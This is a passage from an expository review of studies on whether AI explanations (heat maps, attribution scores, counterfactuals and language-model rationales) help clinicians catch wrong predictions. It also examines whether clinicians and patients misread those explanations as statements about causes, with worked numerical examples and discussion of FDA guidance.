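Here $\lambda_k$ sets how heavily the program penalises a violation of rule $k$. In one case, a patient's insulin before lunch had been cut from 6 units to 3, and blood sugar after lunch had risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/l. Under the original scores, this combination counted towards a lower dose. Adding the rules made it count towards a higher dose, which makes medical sense.

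The rules changed the explanation but not the insulin model. If the original score came from the approximation, the correction made the explanation more faithful to the model. If the model had learned to lower the dose in this situation, the correction hid a dangerous error. Specialists who reviewed 40 cases considered 52.5% of the explanation items fully correct before the change and 74.3% after it. The new explanations therefore agreed better with medical opinion, but they did not necessarily describe the model better.

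The reference doses have a similar limitation. Explanations that follow specialists' reasoning may bring junior clinicians' doses closer to those of specialists, which would probably improve insulin treatment. But the experiment did not measure whether those doses would have controlled patients' blood sugar better.

In ten further cases, He and colleagues kept the recommended doses but replaced the explanations with faulty ones, made by shuffling the inputs and their scores. The system's benefit shrank and in some cases turned into harm, especially for junior clinicians. The researchers calculated benefit from accuracy and confidence together, so this result alone does not show how much of the harm came from worse doses and how much from lower confidence. It does suggest that clinicians paid attention to the content of the explanations, unlike the Vienna physicians, who gave similar weight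 to advice with and without a random chart.

DHInsights (2026), a trade publication, describes a study in Nature Medicine in which family doctors and laypeople judged pictures of skin lesions with various kinds of AI advice. According to the publication's account, adding explanations may do more harm than good in some situations because people find them too persuasive.

To tell whether explanations improve doctors' judgement or only make them easier to persuade, researchers need to show doctors both correct and incorrect advice, each with and without an explanation. Suppose an explanation raises the acceptance of correct advice from 60% to 75% and of incorrect advice from 20% to 35%. Doctors now accept more advice of both kinds, but the gap between the two acceptance rates is still 40 points. Festor and colleagues varied the advice but always showed explanations, while He and colleagues varied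 the explanations without deliberately making the doses wrong. A diagnosis experiment that used deliberately biased models varied both the advice and the explanations.

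## Chest X-ray heat maps and the test with biased models

In an experiment with deliberately biased models, published in the journal JAMA in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose patients who had acute respiratory failure, a sudden inability to take in enough oxygen or breathe out enough carbon dioxide. The cause could be pneumonia, heart failure, COPD or a combination of these. The diagnosis matters because doctors usually give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics (drugs that remove excess fluid) for heart failure and steroids for a flare-up of COPD.

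Each clinician worked through nine written cases, or vignettes, in an online survey. Each vignette gave the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray, and the clinician judged how likely each of the three diseases was to be a cause. Two vignettes had no model input, to measure baseline accuracy. Six included a model's score from 0 to 100 for each disease, and the last included the opinion of an imaginary colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the scores and 231 to see the scores alone.

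Three of the six vignettes with a model used a standard, reasonably accurate one, and the other three used a model that was biased on one disease. The trial's registration, reproduced in trials.co's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, describes three biased versions. One always gave a high score for heart failure to patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, and another always gave a high score for pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. The third always gave a high score for COPD if the X-ray had gone through a certain image filter. Each biased version gave the standard scores for the other two diseases. The clinicians did not know which kind of model they were seeing.

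### What a heat map shows

The heat maps came from Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping). *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) is a review of 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Grad-CAM was the most common method, used in 20 of them.

A typical image network contains filters that respond to visual patterns. Each filter produces a coarse grid that records how strongly its pattern appears at each place in the image. Grad-CAM takes the grids from the last layer of filters and calculates the heat at place $p$ as

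$$H(p) = \max\Bigl(0,\; \sum_k w_k A_k(p)\Bigr)$$

Here $A_k(p)$ is the strength of pattern $k$ at location $p$. The weight $w_k$ measures how much the disease score would rise if the pattern became slightly stronger, averaged over the whole image.

Suppose a pneumonia model has one filter for cloudy lung tissue, with a weight of 2, and one for thin bone, with a weight of 3. In an elderly patient's X-ray, cloudiness has a strength of 1 in the left lung, and thin bone has a strength of 4 at the shoulder. Multiplying weight by strength gives a heat of 2 in the lung and 12 at the shoulder, so the program colours the shoulder most strongly.

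The colour shows where the strongest evidence for pneumonia came from, but not what it was. A metal marker at the shoulder could produce the same map as thin bone. The map also leaves out evidence against the disease, because the formula sets negative values to zero. In the trial, clinicians saw a heat map only if the score was above 50, so they would have seen no map if a model missed a disease.

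Heat maps can expose serious faults in a model. Some models trained to detect a collapsed lung have learned to recognise the tube that doctors insert to treat it, and a map that highlights the tube would reveal this. Erasing the tube from the image would probably lower the model's score for a collapsed lung, but removing it from the patient would not treat the condition.

### Accuracy with standard and biased models

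Accuracy was the proportion of the clinicians' assessments that were correct. The table gives the changes from the baseline.

| Display | Accuracy | Change in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 73% | – |
| Standard model | 76% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with heat maps | 77% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 62% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heat maps | 64% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

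The biased model harmed clinicians' performance much more than the standard model helped it. Adding heat maps to the biased model recovered 2.3 points of the loss, but this was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The 1.5 points that heat maps added to the standard model's benefit may also be due to chance, since the intervals with and without heat maps overlap widely.

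The researchers had expected heat maps to undo part of the damage. Malcom and Smith's university news article, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, gives the example of maps that highlighted areas of low bone density in patients over 80. Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, that the maps were meant to be obviously wrong, showing that the model relied entirely on areas unrelated to the disease. The team expected clinicians to notice and disregard the scores, but "this was surprisingly not the case".

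She also said that the explanations had "seemingly no effect" on overreliance, which is slightly too strong. The interval excludes a full recovery of the 11.3 points lost, but includes a recovery of up to 7.2, nearly two-thirds of the loss. The trial therefore shows that these heat maps were not an adequate safeguard, though they may have helped.

Most of the loss came from lower specificity, meaning clinicians diagnosed diseases the patients did not have. This was a result of the design, in which all three biased models gave scores that were too high. The trial did not test models that gave scores that were too low. Malcom and Smith quote Jenna Wiens, a senior member of the team, on a model trained on data in which doctors underdiagnosed heart failure in women. Such a model would give some women scores that are too low, and under the trial's rule a score of 50 or less would have no heat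 map.

The results also allow a rough estimate of how much bias a hospital could tolerate. If the model is biased in a share $p$ of cases, average accuracy without heat maps still rises as long as

$$2.9\,(1-p) > 11.3\,p$$

This holds when $p$ is below about 20%, or below about 33% with heat maps. Both limits are uncertain. An average gain would also be unfair to patients over 80 if the extra errors affected only them.

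### From a highlighted bone to a useless score

Suppose the model gives an 84-year-old a pneumonia score of 90 and the heat map highlights the shoulder. To use the map correctly, the clinician first has to realise that the score would probably fall if the bone looked younger, which answers the model question. The clinician then has to consider that pneumonia does not thin the bones, so the score might have been just as high if the lungs had been clear. Both steps are needed to conclude that the score carries no information about whether this patient has pneumonia.

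The heat map supplies only the first step of this argument, and even that step is uncertain because a highlighted region may matter less to the model than its colour suggests. Editing the region and running the model again would check this directly, but the clinicians in the trial had only the finished map. As Jabbour said in the university's article, "the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating".

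Concluding that the patient does not have pneumonia would also be a mistake. Some 84-year-olds do have it, and for them the score of 90 is right by luck. A clinician who estimated a 40% chance of pneumonia before seeing the score should keep that estimate, because the score adds no information, just as the sepsis model's estimate added none for the doctor who had already ordered the blood culture.

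Some clinicians may even have found the highlighted bone reassuring, because thin bones are a sign of age and older people are more likely to get pneumonia. A good model could reasonably raise its score somewhat for an old patient. The biased model's fault was that it gave every patient over 80 a high score, which a map of one patient's X-ray can't show. A table of the model's scores for many patients over 80, with and without pneumonia, would have revealed it.

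### Would clinicians do better in practice?

An online survey differs from a hospital ward in ways that could affect the result in either direction. Clinicians on a ward can examine the patient again or order another test, which would help them catch a wrong score. But they are also busier, and may spend less time on a heat map than survey participants do.

Ud Din and colleagues found only four studies that tested explanations with real or nearly real patient encounters. In one, 45 emergency physicians received a model's predictions with Grad-CAM maps while interpreting chest X-rays for COVID-19 pneumonia, and they did not change their diagnoses. In another, diagnoses of narrowed neck arteries improved significantly across three centres. The emergency study suggests that doctors may react less strongly to a model in practice than in the vignettes, whether the model is right or wrong.

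The participants' training may also have affected the result. They were younger than average, and The Hospitalist reports that the study focused on clinicians who make treatment decisions, while others might understand the explanations better. Radiologists, for example, read images for a living. But in a mammography experiment that Ud Din and colleagues describe, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions, and heat maps did not reduce their reliance on incorrect suggestions, even when the researchers added numerical information. So skill in reading images does not seem to be enough. Teaching clinicians what a highlighted bone implies about a score might work better, but the JAMA trial did not compare clinicians with and without such training.

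The biases in the trial were also crude, which should have made them easier to detect than the biases of real models. MIT IMES's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* describes chest X-ray models that could predict a patient's age, gender and race. The better a model predicted these traits, the more its diagnostic accuracy tended to differ between groups of patients. Such a model might make only slightly more errors in one group, and its heat maps might still highlight the lungs.

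The objection that the trial tested only one kind of heat map is harder to dismiss, because other explanations could make the argument about the bone easier to make. A counterfactual explanation might show the same X-ray with denser bones and a score of 20 instead of 90. The clinician would then see the answer to the model question rather than infer it.

### Why most imaging studies report a benefit

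The review's findings seem at first to contradict the JAMA trial. Of the 34 studies that measured diagnostic decisions, 23 reported a positive effect, six had mixed results, four found no effect and one found a negative effect. The review does not include the JAMA trial, which had 457 clinicians, more than half as many as the review's 51 studies combined (861).

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies made different comparisons. Ud Din and colleagues cite a positive effect in a study where 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% without a model to 88.5% with a model and heat maps. But the model's prediction alone had already raised it to 87.7%, and the further 0.8 points were not statistically significant. If heat maps were credited with the whole gain over baseline, the standard model in the JAMA trial would also count as a success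 for them, because accuracy with the model and heat maps was 4.4 points above baseline.

The studies were also mostly small, with a median of ten clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% of them as having a high risk of bias, partly because of their size. Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong predictions, as the JAMA trial did. Two found that they do, two found that they make matters worse, one had mixed results and one found no effect. In one of the negative studies, ten clinicians followed the model in 86% of cases, even when the researchers had deliberately chosen cases that it got wrong.

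The two positive studies did not rely on standard heat maps. One presented arguments for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed clinicians similar past cases. Both approaches require a comparison, which may be why they helped, but the studies had only 10 and 16 participants. The review also includes an experiment with 118 people in which counterfactual images scored higher than two kinds of heat map for understanding, trust and satisfaction. These people were not medical experts, and none of the three measures shows whether they could recognise a wrong prediction.

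The review is therefore good evidence that clinicians often diagnose better with a model that includes explanations. It provides much less evidence that the explanations cause the improvement, and almost none that heat maps help clinicians reject a bad prediction.

### Written explanations from language models

A language model can put an explanation into words, so the reader does not have to interpret colours. The skin-lesion study that DHInsights reported on tested such explanations with both lay people and doctors. In an earlier version of the study, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 lay people to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without a model that was right about ten of them. The table shows the change in their accuracy, in percentage points, with each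 display.

| Display | Model right | Model wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Compared with the prediction alone, the written explanation raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the model was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the model was wrong. It gave the best overall result because the model was usually right. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate model, the explanation would lower overall accuracy once the model was right less than about 58% of the time. Lay people were more accurate with these explanations mainly because they followed the model more, not because they could better judge when it was right.

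The way the researchers produced the text helps explain this. One model classified the photograph, then a language model, GPT-4V, wrote a reason for the prediction. The text justified a given answer rather than describing what the first model had computed, so there was no reason to expect it to be faithful. In one case, the first model mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma. The explanation was that the mole's two halves had different shapes, which sounds convincing to anyone who does not know that harmless moles can also be irregular.

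The 153 primary care doctors in the study had the harder task of naming the disease in their own words. Without help, their first answer was right in 11.5% of cases. The prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points and the written explanation by 17.7, although the difference was not statistically significant. Wrong predictions barely changed the doctors' accuracy, whichever display they saw. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* quotes Xu's view that a doctor "already has a diagnosis in mind" and checks the model against it.

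This may be true, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. The doctors' accuracy started at 11.5%, so it could not fall far even if a wrong prediction misled many of them. The hospital clinicians in the JAMA trial started at 73% and lost 11.3 points. In the same task, 320 medical students relied more on the model than the doctors did, which is better evidence for the value of expertise. Even the doctors seemed more vulnerable when they saw the model's answer before forming their own. In that condition, the share who were right only when the model was right rose by 19 points with written explanations, the largest increase for any display.

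Written explanations did help the doctors in one way, by making their confidence match their accuracy better. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without the model. A doctor who knows when they are unsure can ask a dermatologist, although the experiment did not allow this.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found more favourable results in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The others saw output from the language model GPT-4 in one of three forms: a short answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. Radiologists with the step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those who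 worked alone, and 7.2 points more often than those with the short answer.

Spitzer and colleagues' figures suggest that step-by-step reasoning did not help radiologists find the model's errors, although the paper concludes that it did. When both the diagnosis and the reasons were wrong, radiologists accepted the diagnosis in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the short answer. With step-by-step reasoning, they accepted correct diagnoses about as often when the reasons were faulty (94.0%) as when they were sound (90.8%). The list of five diagnoses was the most misleading, since radiologists accepted its wrong first choice in 80% of cases when the reasons were also wrong.

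Part of the gain came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it produced step-by-step reasoning and in 75% when it gave a short answer. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference, but it was no longer significant when the researchers kept only the cases in which all three forms of output were right or all three were wrong. GPT-4's successors make fewer mistakes, but these results give little reason to expect that a written explanation will help a doctor notice the mistakes that remain.

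### What the FDA asks for

The JAMA trial was a response to guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. As Malcom and Smith describe it, the agency wanted developers to make a model's logic transparent so that clinicians could review it. Their description fits the FDA's 2022 guidance on clinical decision support software. A new version replaced that guidance on 6 January 2026, according to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026).

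Both versions interpret a 2016 law that exempts some software from regulation as a medical device. The current version is FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). One condition for the exemption is that the software is meant to let professionals "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, so a chest X-ray model like those in the trial would count as a device with or without heat maps. The condition matters more for programs that use laboratory values and other records.

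According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that, to meet the condition, the software or its labelling state the intended use, the patient population and the required inputs, and describe in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm. The list includes neither attribution scores nor heat maps. An article in the National Law Review explains that the agency also considers how urgent the decision is and how far the software automates it. An intensive-care alarm that leaves staff a few minutes to respond may therefore fail the condition even if it shows why it went off. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the document never specifically mentions artificial intelligence.

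The condition covers what the software is intended to do, and its wording does not require a developer to show that clinicians can recognise a wrong recommendation. Such a test would be useful, because clinicians in the JAMA trial followed the model's scores even when heat maps showed what the scores were based on. A plain description of the validation could have protected them better if it had included the fact that the model gave high pneumonia scores to patients over 80 whether or not they were sick. Jabbour advised researchers to look for such behaviour before a hospital starts to use the model.

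## Do people read explanations as statements about causes?

In the X-ray trial, heat maps did little to stop clinicians from following a wrong score, even though the maps showed where the score came from. Readers can also infer too much from an explanation. Someone who learns that body weight contributed heavily to their predicted diabetes risk may conclude that losing weight would prevent the disease. That may well be true, but the explanation does not show that it is.

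To find out how often people mistake explanations for statements about causes, researchers have to distinguish between wanting advice, believing in a cause and acting on that belief. For example, a doctor may ask what to do about a high score without having any view about causes, while another may think that an input causes an illness but see no safe way to change it.

### Buying an office plant to earn more

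People often express causes through counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened if something had been different. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems’ predictions skew lay users’ causal intuitions*, give the example of a runner who loses a race after taking a painkiller that causes tiredness. People blame the painkiller more if the runner could have taken another one without this side effect. Counterfactual explanations of a model have the same form, although they describe only the model's output. Tešić and Hahn tested whether lay people still read them as statements about the world.

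In their first experiment, 93 adults from the UK and Ireland considered nine factors while advising an imaginary friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. Some factors, such as an advanced degree, plausibly raise pay. Others, such as owning an office plant, have no obvious connection with pay, and renting a penthouse is more likely to result from high pay than to cause it. One group saw only the factors. A second group also learned that an AI system had used them to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group saw the prediction and a counterfactual explanation for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

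Participants rated from 0 to 100 whether they expected people with each factor to earn more. They also rated whether they would recommend the factor to Tom as a way to increase his salary, and the researchers used this second rating to measure causal belief.

| Rating | Effect of seeing the prediction | Further effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| People with this factor earn more | Higher | No significant difference |
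| Tom should acquire it to earn more | No significant difference | Higher |

The explanations therefore made participants more willing to recommend a change but did not clearly convince them that the factor was a better predictor. The exceptions were the advanced degree and the choice between the public and private sectors. Participants already recommended these strongly, so the ratings had little room to rise.

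A recommendation is only indirect evidence of a causal belief. Someone who doubts that a plant would help might still recommend one because it is unlikely to do harm. Participants may also have assumed that the researchers wanted them to use the explanation they had just read.

The statistics probably make the result look more certain than it is. Tešić and Hahn report a small effect size of 0.03, meaning the display accounted for about 3% of the variation in the ratings. This figure is consistent with an analysis that treats all 837 ratings (93 people times nine factors) as if each came from a different person. Ratings from the same person tend to be alike, so they provide less evidence than the same number from separate people. But the explanations raised the recommendations again in a second experiment with 271 new participants, which makes a chance result less likely.

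### A warning about correlation

The second experiment also tested a remedy by having half of the participants read a note that correlation does not imply causation. For those who saw explanations, the note included a statement that the explanations were about correlations the system had found, "not about which factors are actually causing higher salary".

Among people who saw explanations, those who also saw the note gave significantly lower recommendations. Their ratings were no longer significantly higher than those of people who had seen only the prediction. The note made no significant difference in the other groups. This suggests that many readers can correct a causal interpretation once somebody points it out.

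However, the study's conditions made the warning more likely to work. Participants saw it at the start and again before they answered the questions, and the whole session took less than nine minutes on average. A hospital that printed the same warning in a training manual could not expect it to work as well months later. The result also comes from comparing two groups of about 45 people, and of all the results it is the most likely to weaken in an analysis that accounts for repeated ratings from the same person.

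A general warning also doesn't help readers tell plausible causes, such as a degree, from implausible ones, such as an office plant. Recommendations seemed to fall for almost all the factors, so such a warning could discourage people from making helpful changes. A patient who reads that a model has only learned correlations might dismiss smoking along with an irrelevant blood marker.

Tešić and Hahn expect explanations to influence people at least as much on topics they know less about than salaries. They found that recommendations rose even for factors that participants considered poor predictors, and they argue that people are likely to see most factors in an unfamiliar field as poor predictors. This is plausible for a patient reading about an unfamiliar protein, but the experiments did not test it. They also did not test attribution scores, which lack the "if" that encourages a causal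 reading.

### Deciding how to avoid diabetes

Interviews from Canada suggest that lay people can also read attribution scores causally. In *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) interviewed 32 people without technical knowledge of AI and showed them cards illustrating 12 kinds of information about a prediction. In one task, participants imagined that a program had predicted their diabetes risk. The cards were mock-ups, and the researchers wanted to learn which ones people would find useful for purposes such as checking the prediction or lowering their risk.

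All participants found the attribution scores easy to understand. But some assumed that the scores measured causal effects, usually when they were looking for ways to improve the outcome. One noticed that body weight scored higher than exercise and decided to change their diet rather than go to the gym every day. Another said, "you could target the biggest factors."

Body weight does affect the risk of diabetes, so the mistake here was using the scores to choose between diet and exercise. Exercise may lower the risk partly by reducing weight, so a model that already includes weight may give exercise a low score, as happened with smoking in the simulated kidney patients. The score for exercise also does not show how much more this person could exercise, or how much weight they could lose by eating less.

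Knowing that correlation is not causation did not always stop participants from reading the scores as statements about causes. One participant wanted to know how strong the evidence was because a correlation "doesn't mean it's a direct cause". Yet the same person compared the scores for blood sugar and calorie intake and decided to focus on blood sugar, although what people eat affects their blood sugar.

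Jin and colleagues do not report how many participants made causal assumptions. The task also encouraged these assumptions, because the researchers asked which cards would help a person adjust their lifestyle to lower the risk. People given that question and a set of scores will naturally try to answer it with the scores. The interviews therefore show that some people readily interpret the scores as causal, but not how common this would be among patients who simply received a prediction.

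### Cardiologists who asked what to do next

Clinicians know a lot about what causes disease, but they also want explanations to help them decide what to do. Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, reviewed 16 studies of hospital staff. Staff mostly used explanations to check whether an output was sound, and they wanted information they could act on. Checking a prediction does not require reading the explanation as a statement about causes. For example, a doctor who sees that a high predicted risk rests on an implausible laboratory value can repeat the test without deciding whether that value causes harm.

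The wish for advice was especially clear in a Japanese study of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Doctors can treat it with catheter ablation, which destroys small areas of heart tissue, but the irregular rhythm often returns. *An Explainable AI Application (AF'fective) to Support Monitoring of Patients* (She, Siriaraya and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that estimates the risk of recurrence from seven features of an electrocardiogram (ECG) and explains each estimate with SHAP. Seven cardiologists tried the tool with data from 11 patients and were then interviewed.

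The cardiologists liked the explanations, but a key request was "Then what should I do?" One complained that the tool produced a number for each item without indicating what to do about it. The researchers report that the physicians treated every feature as a "treatable item". An earlier version, which highlighted parts of the ECG curve instead of listing named features, could not be read this way. Names with numbers beside them may look more like a list of problems to solve. However, different cardiologists saw the two versions, so other differences between the groups could also explain the change.

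Treating an ECG feature could easily go wrong. One of the seven features is whether the PR interval, the delay between the electrical signals of the upper and lower chambers of the heart, exceeds 185 milliseconds. Suppose a long interval raises the predicted risk. Flecainide, a drug that doctors use to prevent atrial fibrillation, can lengthen the interval. A patient who started taking it could then receive a higher predicted risk while the real risk fell. One cardiologist in the study made a related point when he asked for information about medication, so that a doctor could tell whether a drug had caused a change in the ECG.

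She and her colleagues warn that the features are signs of atrial fibrillation and do not identify causes such as heavy drinking or sleep apnoea. They also suggest that even experienced cardiologists might expect to eliminate the risk by dealing with each feature. The paper's quotations are weak evidence for this suggestion. In the one after the claim, a cardiologist says he would like to know which factors go with the risk score and what treatment the patient is receiving. The speaker who asked "Then what should I do?" may even have realised that the scores did not contain the answer.

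### Treatment ideas from hypothetical blood values

A German study came closer to recording causal beliefs, because clinicians described the treatments they might base on an explanation. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist about a prototype that predicts decompensation, a sudden worsening of heart failure. They had trained the model on only 173 sets of blood values, enough to produce realistic explanations but not to guide real care. For one patient, the participants saw a SHAP chart, a table of counterfactual explanations and a simple rule.

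Twelve of the 15 participants ranked the SHAP chart first. Four thought it could help them derive treatment steps, and six thought the counterfactual table could. None said this about the rule. One cardiologist with 30 years of experience said the table showed "which therapeutic paths we should pursue to lower the patient's risk".

Others objected to this use. In the table, raising haemoglobin lowered the predicted risk more than lowering NT-proBNP, a substance that the heart releases under strain. One cardiologist found this interesting but warned that it might lead someone to give a blood transfusion mistakenly. The cardiologist evidently understood that the table could describe the model correctly and still be a bad guide to treatment.

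Medical knowledge explains the warning. Patients with worsening heart failure retain fluid, which dilutes the blood and lowers the measured haemoglobin. A diuretic removes the fluid, so it can raise haemoglobin and relieve the heart. A transfusion also raises haemoglobin, but it adds fluid to a circulation that already has too much. As with lactate, the model's output would be the same for both treatments if they produced the same blood values.

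Some of the actions participants had in mind were safer than others. One cardiologist said they would use the SHAP chart when setting drug doses and would also look into anaemia or iron deficiency. A low haemoglobin value is a good reason to look for anaemia, whatever role it plays in the model. Changing a dose because of a SHAP score is harder to justify, because it requires evidence about the drug's effect.

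Six participants also mistook the rows of the counterfactual table at first for measurements of the same patient over time, but each row was a separate hypothetical case. A doctor who makes this mistake might think that the patient had already improved as haemoglobin rose. The researchers recommend clearer labels and training, which should solve this problem more easily than the causal one.

Haas and colleagues also want designers to restrict counterfactual explanations to feasible changes, and She and colleagues recommend choosing features that doctors can act on. These filters would remove useless suggestions such as changing a patient's age, but they would keep haemoglobin, because doctors can raise it with a transfusion. An explanation that lists only changeable inputs may be more misleading, since readers could assume somebody chose them because changing them helps.

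### A ranking of signs

In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) measured more directly whether explanations change what clinicians think. They recruited 39 nurses and physicians at two American university hospitals and showed them five artificial but realistic patients. A neural network had classified each patient as at high risk of dying or needing intensive care within 24 hours. The clinicians ranked the five features they thought best indicated this risk. They then saw an attribution explanation, a counterfactual explanation and a rule, in random order, and could revise the ranking after each one.

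| Explanation | Average number of rankings changed |
|---|---|
| Attribution scores | 0.81 |
| Rule | 0.68 |
| Counterfactual | 0.54 |

After statistical adjustment for order and other differences, attribution scores changed significantly more rankings than either of the other two. This contrasts with the idea that counterfactuals are especially persuasive, but the two results concern different beliefs. Tešić and Hahn asked what Tom should change, whereas the clinicians ranked signs of danger.

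One of the study's examples shows why the difference matters. The attribution explanation gave a high score to the oxygen level in the patient's breathing gas. According to the counterfactual explanation, the patient would have dropped out of the highest-risk 5% with less oxygen, a slower heart rate, slower breathing and higher blood pressure. As in surgery, staff tend to turn up the oxygen for patients who are doing badly, so a clinician can sensibly move it up a list of warning signs. Turning it down would lower the predicted risk while putting the patient in danger. The new ranking would be the same whether the clinician had learned that oxygen is a useful sign or had wrongly concluded that it causes the deterioration.

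Brown and colleagues conclude from the changed rankings that explanations can improve clinical decisions. The study does not support this, because it had no correct ranking to compare the answers with, and the clinicians made no treatment decisions.

Neither this survey nor the German and Japanese interviews measured clinicians' causal beliefs before and after they saw an explanation. An experiment could do so by asking clinicians how well each input indicates danger and how the patient's risk would change if staff altered it. It should include both inputs whose effects doctors know from trials and unfamiliar ones, since clinicians' training probably makes them less likely to misjudge the effect of oxygen than that of a new protein. As in the salary experiment, one group should see the prediction without an explanation.

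It is unclear whether clinicians would act on such beliefs. Explanations hardly changed prescriptions in the sepsis experiment that measured exact doses, but those doctors also had an explicit recommendation. Readers who see a list of risk factors without a recommendation have more room to work out a treatment themselves.

### Causal wording in research papers

Researchers who know that scores are not causal effects still describe them in causal language, partly because such language is so common in ordinary English. Brown and colleagues, for example, write of features that are important for "determining" a patient's risk. "Determine" can mean "find out", as when a nurse uses a thermometer to determine whether a patient has a fever, or "cause", as when an infection determines whether the patient has one. Brown and colleagues asked their participants only about features that indicate risk,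 but a reader who sees "determining" in a summary can't tell which meaning they intend.

The same ambiguity appears in clinicians' speech. A cardiologist in the German interviews called NT-proBNP "the key driver of decompensation risk" and thought it made sense that the risk would fall if NT-proBNP fell. The internist pointed out that doctors can't influence NT-proBNP directly. Both could agree that it is an excellent sign of a failing heart, but the word "driver" makes it sound like part of the disease process.

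Labels on a screen can also have this effect. The atrial fibrillation tool displayed "risk and protective factors", although She and colleagues caution against causal readings in the same paper. Calling a feature "protective" because its score is negative suggests that it shields the patient. A careless reader might have interpreted the asthma score in the pneumonia model this way. A label such as "lowered the predicted risk" would be longer but accurate.

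Some statements go beyond ambiguous wording. The anaesthesia review credited SHAP with finding modifiable targets, which is a claim about what doctors should change. Haas and colleagues, citing earlier work, list causality among the qualities that explainable AI can enhance, although they label their own counterfactual table as hypothetical and not as treatment advice. Such a list may lead other researchers to think that an explanation method supplies causal knowledge, even though the three methods in the Haas study describe only the model.

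Wording is still poor evidence of what researchers believe. The atrial fibrillation paper uses the word "protective", although its researchers plainly understood the problem. The wording matters mainly because some readers see only the abstract, or a screen with the label on it.

### Lowering cholesterol by 40 mg/dl

*Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (Hossain, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes software, tested on heart disease data, that checks models for fairness before release and explains their predictions. One of its sample explanations is "Reducing chol by 40 mg/dL would reduce predicted risk". As written, this describes how the model's output would change if the cholesterol value were lower. Removing the word "predicted" would turn it into a claim about the patient's actual risk.

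Readers may give too little weight to the word "predicted". The explanations in the salary experiment also stated only what the AI system "would have predicted", yet people who read them became more willing to recommend an office plant. Hossain and colleagues encourage a causal reading when they describe such explanations as support for "actionable model outputs".

Even the weaker claim needs checking for each patient. One of their models combines 100 small decision trees. Suppose its prediction rises with cholesterol in a single step, at 240 mg/dl. Entering 210 instead of 250 would lower the prediction, but entering 190 instead of 230, or 250 instead of 290, would not change it. Running the model once with each value would show whether the prediction changes.

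For the stronger claim, more has to be true:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The model predicts a lower risk | A second run with only cholesterol changed |
| Similar patients with lower cholesterol have less heart disease | Accurate predictions for such patients |
| Lowering cholesterol reduces the risk of heart disease | Randomised trials or other causal evidence |
| A certain drug or diet would reduce this patient's risk | Evidence about that treatment in similar patients |

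The step from the second row to the third can fail because of past treatment. Suppose that a drug lowers cholesterol from 240 to 200 and reduces everyone's risk by 4 percentage points. Untreated patients with a cholesterol of 240 have a risk of 20%. Of the patients with a cholesterol of 200, four in five are ordinary patients with a risk of 16%. The rest are patients with a family history of heart disease that the model can't see. Their risk was 40%, and the drug has reduced it to 36%. The average risk at 200 is then

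$$0.8 \times 16\% + 0.2 \times 36\% = 20\%$$

The model predicts 20% at both cholesterol levels, so an explanation would correctly show that lowering cholesterol doesn't change the predicted risk. Yet the drug would help every patient at 240. If fewer of the patients at 200 had a family history, the predicted risk would be lower at 200 than at 240, but the difference would be smaller than the true effect.

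The word "risk" causes another difficulty. Hossain and colleagues' main dataset, 303 patient records from Cleveland, contains diagnoses of existing heart disease. A model trained on it estimates the probability that a patient has the disease now. Lowering cholesterol next month can't change whether the patient's arteries are narrow today, even if it prevents a heart attack in ten years.

Randomised trials have shown that statins prevent heart attacks, so doctors have good reasons to lower high cholesterol. A patient who read the sample sentence as medical advice might therefore do the right thing. But the size of the benefit, the choice of drug and how long the drug takes to work would have to come from the trials, and the advice would still be sound if the model had given cholesterol a score of zero.

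## Methods that build causal knowledge into explanations

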